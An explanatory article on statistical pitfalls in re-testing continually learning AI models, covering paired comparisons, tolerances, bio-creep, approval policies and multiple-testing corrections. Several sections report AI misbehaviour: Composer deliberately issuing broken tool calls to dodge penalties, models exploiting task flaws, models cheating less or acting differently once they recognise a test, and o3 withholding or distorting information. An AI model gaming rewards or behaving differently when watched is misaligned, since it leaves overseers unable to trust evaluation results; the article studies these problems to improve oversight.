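# Statistical pitfalls of repeatedly re-evaluating a changing model

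## What re-evaluating a changing model involves, and where errors enter

Re-evaluation means testing an AI model again after it has changed. Developers of language models run tests before release to estimate how often a model does things they care about, such as solving a task, refusing a harmful request, or deleting a file without permission. Once the model changes, those estimates may no longer hold, and someone has to repeat the tests. Ordinary statistics can handle a single repeat, but repeating the tests every week, for many behaviours, with the same questions and a limited budget, produces errors that a single test does not have.

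A checkpoint is a frozen copy of the model saved at one point in its training or continued learning. The evaluation set is the collection of prompts or tasks that evaluators keep out of training and use to test each checkpoint. A trial is one run on one prompt. The behaviour rate is the probability that a trial on an input drawn from a stated distribution shows the behaviour being measured.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

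In early 2026 the big public chatbots still ran on fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Telling such a model that it did well doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's short essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes the life of a model like this as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the test results useful because people use the same model that evaluators tested until the next update, when evaluators test again.

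A continually learning model has no such fixed point. The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests on malware, exploits and secure coding, then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploitation than the evaluators found. Most users who push back on a refusal are legitimate, so training on their satisfaction gradually makes CodeBot more willing to comply. It may also come to behave more cautiously on prompts that look like tests than on ordinary ones. These changes can happen without an attacker because later learning overwrites the same weights that hold the safety training.

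That argument has no measurements behind it, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provided some in April. It tested agents, meaning models that act through tools or in a simulated environment, every 20 learning steps. All their stored experience came from harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply in the first steps and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and in longer runs, safety kept declining beyond 800 steps.

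Those agents learned by storing experience in memory. The Oxford essay distinguishes this from continual learning proper because a developer can delete a bad document but cannot reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. The distinction matters for repair but much less for testing, since behaviour drifted either way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the agent's state as its weights, memory, tools and workflow, and places a safety check at every change of that state. A checkpoint of such an agent should therefore include its memory and tools as well as its weights.

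### A model that ships every few hours

The Oxford essay judged continual learning at scale to be some way off for frontier models. Two months later Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described something close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, sets out a method for training Cursor's own model, Composer, on its live traffic using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

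Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, computes how to adjust the weights, and runs the adjusted model through its test suites to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. So Composer is still frozen while any one user talks to it, and each version is tested, unlike CodeBot's successors. But a developer who shipped at that pace for 50 weeks would release 1,680 checkpoints, and could make a wrong decision about each one.

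The training reward can be a poor guide to what has gone wrong with a model, as Cursor found while training Composer. The company at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by deliberately making a broken call, and training pushed it towards doing so. Later the reward favoured asking a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply before monitoring caught the problem. In both cases the developer needed a separate measurement of the particular behaviour. This is a reason to test many behaviours at each checkpoint, though doing so multiplies the number of tests.

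The published results also show how hard it is to judge an update from headline figures. In a live comparison on user traffic, Jackson and colleagues report, without margins of error, that edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Given Cursor's traffic, these differences may well be real, but readers cannot check this. The post also does not define what counts as a "significant" regression in the test suites.

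Some loops are slower. *CARE* (2026) reports five rounds of updates to a customer-service model for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, with the earlier production model, GPT-5.4, serving some users throughout as a comparison. At either pace, a test before release is useful only insofar as it predicts behaviour on new inputs, and it can predict poorly. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the validation result when an update was chosen agreed with the result on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Accepting fewer updates let fewer regressions through but did not make the judgement of any given update more accurate.

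### The basic tests

Suppose an agent keeps learning from its work, and its developer saves a checkpoint every week for 50 weeks. Evaluators test each checkpoint for 20 behaviours, with 2,000 trials per behaviour. That comes to 1,000 tests and two million trials. One of the 20 behaviours is deleting files that the user wanted to keep, and any trial in which the agent does this counts as a failure.

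One week the agent fails on 40 of the 2,000 prompts, or 2.0%. This is an estimate of the behaviour rate and will be a little off, because a different 2,000 prompts, or a second run on the same ones, would have given a different count. That discrepancy is sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size. For a proportion p observed in n independent trials, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

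SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.0031

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides sampling error into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, some of which are harder than others. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. The variances (squared standard errors) of the two add up to the total variance. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by running each prompt several times and averaging the scores, but this does not reduce data noise.

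To decide whether an update made the model worse, evaluators start from a null hypothesis, usually that the rate did not change. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, evaluators reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, and so accept a 5% risk of rejecting it when nothing has changed.

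Two mistakes matter in a testing programme: flagging an acceptable checkpoint (a false alarm) and accepting one that is worse than allowed (a false clearance). The p-value threshold limits false alarms. Power, the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is there, protects against false clearances. A test with low power will pass nearly every checkpoint, so "no significant regression" means little unless the reader knows how large a regression the test could have detected.

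### One comparison, analysed two ways

The next week's checkpoint fails on 55 of the same 2,000 prompts, up from 40. The failure rate has risen by 0.75 percentage points, from 2.0% to 2.75%, which may or may not reflect a real worsening.

The obvious method treats the two results as independent samples and combines their standard errors:

SE = √( 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000 + 0.0275 × 0.9725 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.0048

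The rise is 0.0075 / 0.0048 ≈ 1.6 standard errors. The one-sided p-value, which counts only changes for the worse, is about 0.06, so an evaluator with a 5% threshold would approve the update.

But the samples are not independent, because both checkpoints faced the same prompts. Laying the results side by side gives this:

| | New checkpoint fails | New checkpoint does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Old checkpoint fails** | 35 | 5 |
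| **Old checkpoint does not fail** | 20 | 1,940 |

Had the failures been independent, the two checkpoints would have shared about one. They shared 35. Some prompts are simply the sort on which this agent deletes files, and that difficulty affects both scores equally, so it cancels when one subtracts them. In symbols, the variance of a difference is

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

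and the independent-samples method leaves out the last term, the covariance, which is large here. A paired comparison keeps it, by testing two checkpoints on the same prompts and analysing the prompts on which their results differ. Write b for the prompts that only the new checkpoint fails (20) and c for those that only the old one fails (5). Then

difference = (b − c) / n = 15 / 2,000 = 0.0075

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n ≈ 0.0025

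The same rise is now about 3.0 standard errors. Nobody ran a single extra trial.

The sign test leads to the same conclusion without a standard error. If the update made no difference to the failure rate, each of the 25 differing prompts is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The chance of 20 or more heads in 25 tosses is 0.002. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.004. Statisticians call this use of the sign test the exact McNemar test, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose the one-sided version for detecting degraded language models. They were concerned with compressed models, but the arithmetic does not depend on why two versions differ. If anything, the exact test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a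 "mid-p" variant that counts only half the probability of the observed result, which here lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.0020 to 0.0012.

Pairing helps more when the two models are more similar. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models' scores on the same questions. The correlation in the worked example is 0.74, and successive checkpoints of one agent should be at least as similar as models from rival companies.

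The evidence here is the direction of the changes, 20 against 5, rather than their total. When Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice with an identical command, the score still flipped on 1.3% of some 25,000 questions because of rounding in the hardware. On 2,000 prompts that rate would give 26 flips, one more than in the example. (The model got more than half of those questions wrong; a rare behaviour should flip less.) They also tested two variants of the model that used 8-bit numbers in different parts of the computation. Counting flips would not have distinguished the variants, which flipped on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions. In the first, the flips cancelled out and accuracy did not fall. In the second, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy dropped by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

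The paired 95% interval puts the worsening at about 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, while none of these p-values measures its size. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests alone, though many still overstate how certain an interval is. Whether a rise of 0.3 points would be acceptable is a policy decision that the developer has to make before seeing the data.

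### How much a test can detect

Pairing also raises power. Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator expects about 1.25% of prompts to differ and wants to catch a rise of 0.75 points. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the approximation in Kübler and colleagues' paper is

power = 1 − Φ( 1.645 − δ √(n / f) )

where δ is the rise, f the share of prompts that differ, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,000 prompts the power is about 91%. The independent-samples method has about 47% and would miss such a worsening more often than not. If the true rise is only half as large and f stays the same, even the paired test's power drops to about 44%.

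Miller turns the calculation round to give the number of prompts needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(new − old) / δ²

for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test with one answer per prompt. The rise of 0.75 points needs about 1,700 prompts with pairing, and about 6,500 per checkpoint without it. Formulas of this kind hold up on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed sample sizes for three pairs of models, drew 1,000 samples of the prescribed size for each, and got power between 79.6% and 82.7% against a target of 80%. The differences there were 6 to 10 points, however, far larger than the ones a safety evaluator usually looks for.

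Two assumptions should be checked before anyone relies on these numbers. The first is that the prompts are independent. Evaluators often write many prompts from one scenario, and a model that fails on one variant tends to fail on the others. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An error of that size in the running example would make 2,000 trials about as informative as little more than 200 independent ones. Computing the standard error over groups of related prompts corrects for this.

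The other concerns the weekly chart of scores. If the prompts never change, the variation between weeks reflects only prediction noise and whatever the agent has learned. The chart can't show data noise, because every point depends on the same selection of prompts. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. Repeating the test would always produce the same two-question lead, but that lead would be almost no evidence of which model is better on new questions. In practice, Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging helps a great deal. On a 500-task coding test, averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap between two training runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. For an agent with weekly checkpoints, that would mean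 combining five weeks of behaviour, which would blur a sudden change. Sampling several answers per prompt from the same checkpoint avoids this problem but requires more trials.

### Where errors enter

The errors described so far concern one behaviour and one update. The whole programme has four further sources of error. First, if evaluators run 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 would raise a false alarm even if the agent never changed. Second, when the evaluation set is reused, developers who see each week's results and adjust training in response will gradually fit the agent to those particular prompts, a bias known as adaptive overfitting. Third, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000, so evaluators would usually see a clean result whether or not the agent has the behaviour. Fourth, a budget of two million trials leaves only 2,000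 for each decision, and a human grader who spent one minute on each trial would need more than 33,000 hours to grade them all.

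## Choosing the reference model and the decline that will be tolerated

In the paired comparison, file deletions rose by about 0.75 percentage points. To judge whether that is acceptable, the developer has to decide what to compare the new checkpoint with (the reference) and how much worse it may be (the tolerance). The developer should write down both decisions before the first test, because someone who has already seen the results can pick whichever reference makes the new checkpoint look best.

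### Three claims about a checkpoint

Write p for the behaviour rate, with a subscript for the week, L for a limit and δ for the tolerance. An evaluator might want to claim any of the following:

- **Fixed limit:** pₜ < L
- **No worse than the predecessor:** pₜ − pₜ₋₁ < δ
- **No worse than the original:** pₜ − p₀ < δ

The original would usually be the checkpoint that went through the fullest review before release.

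A fixed limit is the easiest claim to explain, and it stays the same when the agent changes. But testing against it involves only one model, so the evaluator can't gain precision by pairing results. With 2,000 trials, an evaluator who wants to show at the 5% level that the deletion rate is under 3% needs to see no more than 47 failures, or 2.35%. The checkpoint with 40 failures qualifies, but its successor with 55 does not. If the evaluation prompts are harder than users' real tasks, the measured rate will also be too high to compare fairly with the limit. This matters less when comparing two checkpoints, because both faced the same prompts.

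When each checkpoint is compared only with its predecessor, small tolerated declines can add up to a large one. Comparing with the original instead can allow a large decline in a single step if the agent has improved since then. Suppose the agent's deletion rate falls from 2% to 0.5% over ten weeks. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points against the original, the developer could then ship a checkpoint that deletes files 2.5% of the time, five times as often as the one it replaces.

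The tolerance should depend on how much harm a decline would do. If users give the agent 10,000 tasks a week of the kind being tested, half a percentage point means about 50 more tasks a week with lost files. For a behaviour that starts at 0.01%, the same half point would be a fifty-fold increase, so the 20 behaviours can't all share one tolerance.

### What the null hypothesis protects against

The earlier update from 40 failures to 55 can be checked against an example tolerance of 0.5 points relative to the predecessor. That update raised the failure rate by 0.75 points, with a standard error of 0.25.

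The same data and 5% threshold can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the update is acceptable, meaning that the true rise is at most 0.5 points. The observed rise of 0.75 points is one standard error above that limit, which gives a p-value of 0.16, so the evaluator cannot reject the null hypothesis and ships the update. Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the update is unacceptable. To reject it, the evaluator needs an observed rise significantly below 0.5 points. The observed rise is above 0.5, so they hold the update back.

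The 5% significance threshold limits the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. If the null is that an update is acceptable, a wrong rejection is a false alarm, and the threshold doesn't limit how often bad updates get through. It does limit this if the null is that the update is unacceptable, because a wrong rejection then means clearing a bad update. Medical statisticians call a test with this second null a non-inferiority test, and they use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

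This is why "no significant difference" does not show that an update is safe. It means only that the test failed to reject the first kind of null hypothesis, and the easiest way to get that result is to run a small test. Cutting the test from 2,000 prompts to 200 lowers the paired test's power to detect a rise of 0.75 points from 91% to about 3%. Only two or three prompts would differ between the checkpoints, and the exact test needs at least five, all changing for the worse, to reach significance. Under the other null hypothesis, the same cut would block almost every update, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to use more prompts.

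That protection makes the test hard to pass without many more trials. If the checkpoints' results differ on about 1.25% of prompts, the new one passes only if it fails on at most one more prompt than the old one. An unchanged agent would pass only 64% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes about 4,300 trials per behaviour, more than twice the number budgeted. Widening the tolerance to a full point would raise it to 99% with 2,000 trials, but would allow twice the decline at each update.

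### Bio-creep

If each update may be up to 0.5 points worse than its predecessor, a model can decline by 10 points over 20 updates. An agent that initially deleted files on 2% of prompts could end up deleting them on 12% without any update breaking the rule. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last and becomes the standard for the next.

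This can happen even when each update uses up only part of the tolerance. If each proposed checkpoint is truly 0.2 points worse than the current one, an evaluator who tests for any worsening at the 5% level will catch about one in five. If the developer discards those and ships the rest, the deletion rate climbs by about 3.2 points over 20 proposals. Under the stricter null hypothesis, with its tolerance of 0.5 points, about a third of the proposals pass, and the rate still rises by about 1.3 points.

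After ten such steps, the rate would have risen from 2% to 4%, and comparing the latest model with the original would detect that increase 98% of the time, even with an unpaired test on 2,000 prompts.

### Approval as a sequence of tests

The fullest early treatment of this problem concerns medical software. In 2019 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, was considering whether to let manufacturers update a machine-learning product without a new review each time if they followed a procedure agreed beforehand. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what that procedure should be.

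They treated it as a sequence of hypothesis tests with no fixed end. In each period the manufacturer proposes a new model, possibly a bad one and possibly designed in the light of earlier results. The null hypothesis is that the model is not an acceptable update. An update is acceptable if it is not worse than the reference by more than a margin on any measure and is better on at least one. The second condition is included because manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as extending a patent, without benefiting patients.

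Two simple policies, Baseline and Reset, use different reference models. Baseline compares each proposal with the model that the regulator originally approved, while Reset compares it with the model currently in use. Both run each test at the 5% level, and neither limits the errors that build up over many tests.

The other two policies do. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with *any* model approved before it, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step looks fine. Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of such approvals within a recent window of W periods:

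BAC = E[ number of bad approvals in the last W periods ]

The policy that controls it, aACP-BAC, compares each proposal with all the approved models, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. Because a proposal must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the full level set for that proposal. The levels within a window must add up to no more than the total error budget. The simulations use a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods, which allows roughly 0.013 per proposal if the policy spreads the budget evenly. The budget used by a test becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With an infinite window, this would never happen, and the policy would slowly lose the ability to approve anything.

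The fourth policy, aACP-BABR, rewards real progress. It keeps a list of benchmarks, which are approved models that have also proved better than the previous benchmark, and controls a ratio:

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

Each new benchmark increases the error budget. Dividing by the number of approvals would have been simpler, but a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two equally good models.

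### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated a model that sorts patients into two groups, and scored it on sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The margin for each was 5 points. They ran every simulation 50 times and designed the first two to provoke errors.

In the first, which lasted 200 periods, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. A manufacturer could defend any one of these changes, but every two consecutive changes leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second, which lasted 100 periods, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately worsened and improved, ten periods at a time.

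| Policy | Steady decline: models approved | Final sensitivity | Rise, then swings: models approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 1.0 | 0.788 | 1.0 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 9.9 | 0.715 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 0.779 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| aACP-BAC | 2.0 | 0.778 | 2.9 | 0.799 |
| aACP-BABR | 1.9 | 0.777 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

Reset lost about seven points in the steady decline, more than the 5-point margin allowed. Baseline handled that case well but did badly in the other, where it approved 43 models, good and bad. Nearly all of them beat the original model because it was weak. In its worst window, Baseline made 6.3 bad approvals on average, compared with 0.02 for Reset. Only the two policies that take every previously approved model into account did well in both cases.

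Caution had a price when the proposals were good. In a third simulation, a developer retrained one model on a growing dataset for 40 periods. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but they took different times to get there. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.922 when the policy approved everything, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under both error-controlling policies. In a fourth, where each proposal was 4 points better than the model in use, the averages were 0.790, 0.771 and about 0.755. (Feng and colleagues write that aACP-BABR and Reset finished 4% apart in that simulation. Their own table gives both a final sensitivity of 0.802.)

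These are synthetic models, and 50 runs are too few to estimate how often a rare error occurs. The guarantees also depend on testing each proposal on newly collected patient data, so they do not cover a programme that reuses a fixed set of 2,000 prompts. Still, Reset fails because of its rule, and any programme that compares only with last week's checkpoint would fail in the same way. Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can run indefinitely, since it must eventually either relax its error control or approve good updates very slowly. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy. For an agent with weekly checkpoints, the equivalent would be an occasional full review that sets a new original model for later comparisons.

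### When the population changes

All of this assumed that the patients stay the same. In a fifth simulation, performance rose and fell over time. The proposed model was worse on average, but the policy aACP-BAC approved it at moments when it was better. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the first model.

In 2021 the FDA published an action plan for adaptive medical software. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* describes the plan as comprehensive but neither complete nor implemented. By then *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) had addressed populations that change over time. Its method runs a family of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, and shifts weight towards those that have worked best on recent data. It also lets the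 software abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes by no more than a set amount between nearby periods, the average loss never exceeds this penalty plus a margin. In simulations the method approved updates quickly when the data were stable and abstained more when performance kept dropping.

An agent would abstain by handing the task to a person, which is possible only for some tasks. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole period, so it could hold even if one week were very bad. It requires a new batch of correctly labelled cases from current use every period, which for an agent means regularly grading a sample of its real work.

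### Holding the test still

A reference model is useful only if the test has not changed since that model took it. Most obviously, this means freezing the agent during each test. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that learn by rewriting their own memory, skills or supporting software. It tested successive checkpoints on a fixed set of unseen tasks and locked everything the agent could rewrite during the test. After learning from a failed task, the agents could often complete that task on a second try, but their success on new tasks barely rose and sometimes fell. An agent free to learn from its weekly test would therefore do better on those 2,000 prompts without becoming any safer elsewhere.

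The tasks change too, usually because someone fixes a bug. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains how a public library of AI tests labels each task with a version, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores (new scoring logic, different data, a longer time limit, reworded prompts), and the letter changes when only the way of running the task is different. Scores from versions with different numbers may not be comparable. In February 2026 a test built from machine-learning competitions went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because the time limit for each attempt rose to six minutes. In the guide's illustration, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4. GPT-4o scores 0.920 when rerun on version 4, so about a quarter of the apparent progress came from the change in the test.

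The guide suggests either rerunning the old models on the new version or continuing to test new models on the old one. Only the original and the latest approved checkpoint matter for decisions, so rerunning all 50 checkpoints would be wasteful. Testing those two on the new version takes 4,000 trials per behaviour and requires the developer to have kept them. The guide also advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise. That works as a rough rule, but it uses the standard error of a single score. For unpaired scores of similar precision, two such standard errors equal only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, and unchanged models would exceed that about one time in six.

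The test setup matters at least as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that anyone comparing two systems keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries) or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. In one set of hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scoring rules can have as large an effect. METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, first put GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then disqualified the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a developer had introduced that review between two checkpoints, the estimate would have fallen by about half even if the model's ability had not changed.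 Replacing the model that grades the answers or changing how randomly the agent samples can also shift scores, so the record of each test should include the grading model and the sampling settings.

### Results carried over from an earlier checkpoint

Developers sometimes rely on an earlier checkpoint's results instead of testing the new one. OpenAI (2024) did this for some evaluations of o1, its first full reasoning model. According to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations on the version it released on 5 December. External red teaming (attempts by outside experts to provoke bad behaviour) and the tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, on the same base model, and determined that the earlier results were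 "applicable".

The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the card largely did not test o1, and found the scores on the dangerous-capability tests implausibly low even for an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI disclosed which checkpoint it used for each test. But carrying a result over amounts to claiming that the new checkpoint is no worse than its predecessor, and the card supports this claim with a description of the changes, when a measured difference would be better evidence. One of those changes, better instruction-following, could plausibly raise scores on capability tests. OpenAI's later *o3 mini system card* limited the practice to red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, which used a near-final checkpoint. Every other result came from the final model.

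Human tests are expensive, so it is hard to avoid carrying some results over from one checkpoint to another. Drug regulators face a similar problem and ask for bridging studies, smaller trials that connect a changed product to the evidence for the old one. An evaluator could similarly run a cheap automatic test of the same behaviour on both checkpoints, and carry the human result over only if the difference is convincingly within the tolerance.

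### When the agent recognises the test

Even if the evaluator changes nothing, the agent may come to see the test differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This matters for repeated testing if it changes behaviour, especially if it does so more at one checkpoint than at the next.

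A small experiment in November shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. An evaluator comparing the two models would therefore have measured a 23-point improvement on the plain prompt and a 46-point improvement on the labelled one. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI raised the same doubt about its own result in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Training cut the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%, but better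 recognition of tests might account for some of the drop.

Agents that recognise a test don't always do better on it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved at similar moments in real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61% of the time. The figure was 23% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to distrust the warning. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the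 right purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it substantially. Six models and a rough match between test and real cases are a weak basis for generalising, but they are enough to rule out a standard correction.

Freezing the prompts does not solve this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In the same post, models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them even though it got the level wrong. That favours comparisons over fixed limits. The comparison with last week's checkpoint should suffer least, because an agent's ability to spot a test probably changes little in a week. The comparison with the original, which is the main defence against bio-creep, is the most exposed because it spans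 all 50 weeks. Evaluators can at least record how often each checkpoint mentions being tested, and check the long comparison against graded samples of real work when that rate changes. This will miss any agent that recognises the test without writing it down.

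## Allowing for many tests across behaviours and checkpoints

Even with a sensible reference and tolerance, a 5% threshold limits the risk of error in only one test, and the agent's evaluators run 20 tests a week. Suppose that every test uses fresh prompts, that the results are independent, and that an update has changed nothing. The chance of at least one false alarm that week is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

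At that rate, the 50 or so false alarms expected from an unchanged agent over the year would fall in about 32 different weeks. Ordinary error bars don't correct for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that Miller's methods, including the paired comparison, deal with two models at a time.

False alarms also make real ones hard to find. Suppose that 10 of the year's 1,000 tests involve a real worsening, and that each of those 10 has a 90% chance of detecting it. The evaluators would get about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of their alarms would be wrong.

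### Two error rates

Write R for the number of null hypotheses that evaluators reject in a set of tests, and V for the number they reject wrongly. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong rejection, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are wrong:

FWER = P( V ≥ 1 )

FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

If the null hypothesis is that an update did no harm, rejecting it raises an alarm. A family-wise error rate of 5% means that 19 out of 20 testing programmes would never raise a false alarm. A false discovery rate of 5% allows false alarms as long as they make up, on average, no more than one alarm in 20. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false and the two rates are equal. They differ once the model gets worse at some things, because each true alarm allows more false ones at the same false discovery rate.

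In *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, Robertson and Wason (2018) recommend controlling the family-wise rate when a single wrong rejection would invalidate the whole conclusion. The false discovery rate suits screening, where someone will follow up each finding. Evaluators also have to decide which tests to correct for together. For example, holding the family-wise rate at 5% within each week still leaves a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks.

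### Correcting one week's results

Suppose that in one week, seven of the 20 behaviours have p-values below 0.05. The second smallest p-value, 0.0020, is the file-deletion result from the paired comparison.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 error rate equally among the 20 tests, so each test has a significance threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This works because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false positive rates, however the tests are related.

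Holm's method starts with the same limit as Bonferroni but relaxes it after each rejection. Evaluators sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the first rejection was correct, at most 19 true null hypotheses remain, so dividing by 19 is enough. If it was wrong, the family-wise error has already happened and further rejections can't make it worse. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses.

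The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with a limit of i × 0.05/20, finds the largest p-value at or below its limit, and rejects the hypotheses for that p-value and every smaller one.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
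| 2 (file deletion) | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |
| 7 | 0.0440 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 |

Bonferroni flags two behaviours, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but the procedure still flags that behaviour because the fifth-smallest is within its own limit.

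*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg on a much larger set of 4,848 tests, which compared models question by question before and after a kind of training. Without correction, a 5% threshold could have produced up to about 240 apparent changes by chance. After correction, 32 changes remained, all on coding questions. According to the paper, 32 attempts per question at each checkpoint may have been too few to detect small changes.

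### Tests that keep arriving

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg require all the p-values at once, but the developer has to decide about week 3's update in week 3. Rerunning either procedure every week on all the results so far can change old decisions. In week 40, it might flag an update that users received nine months earlier.

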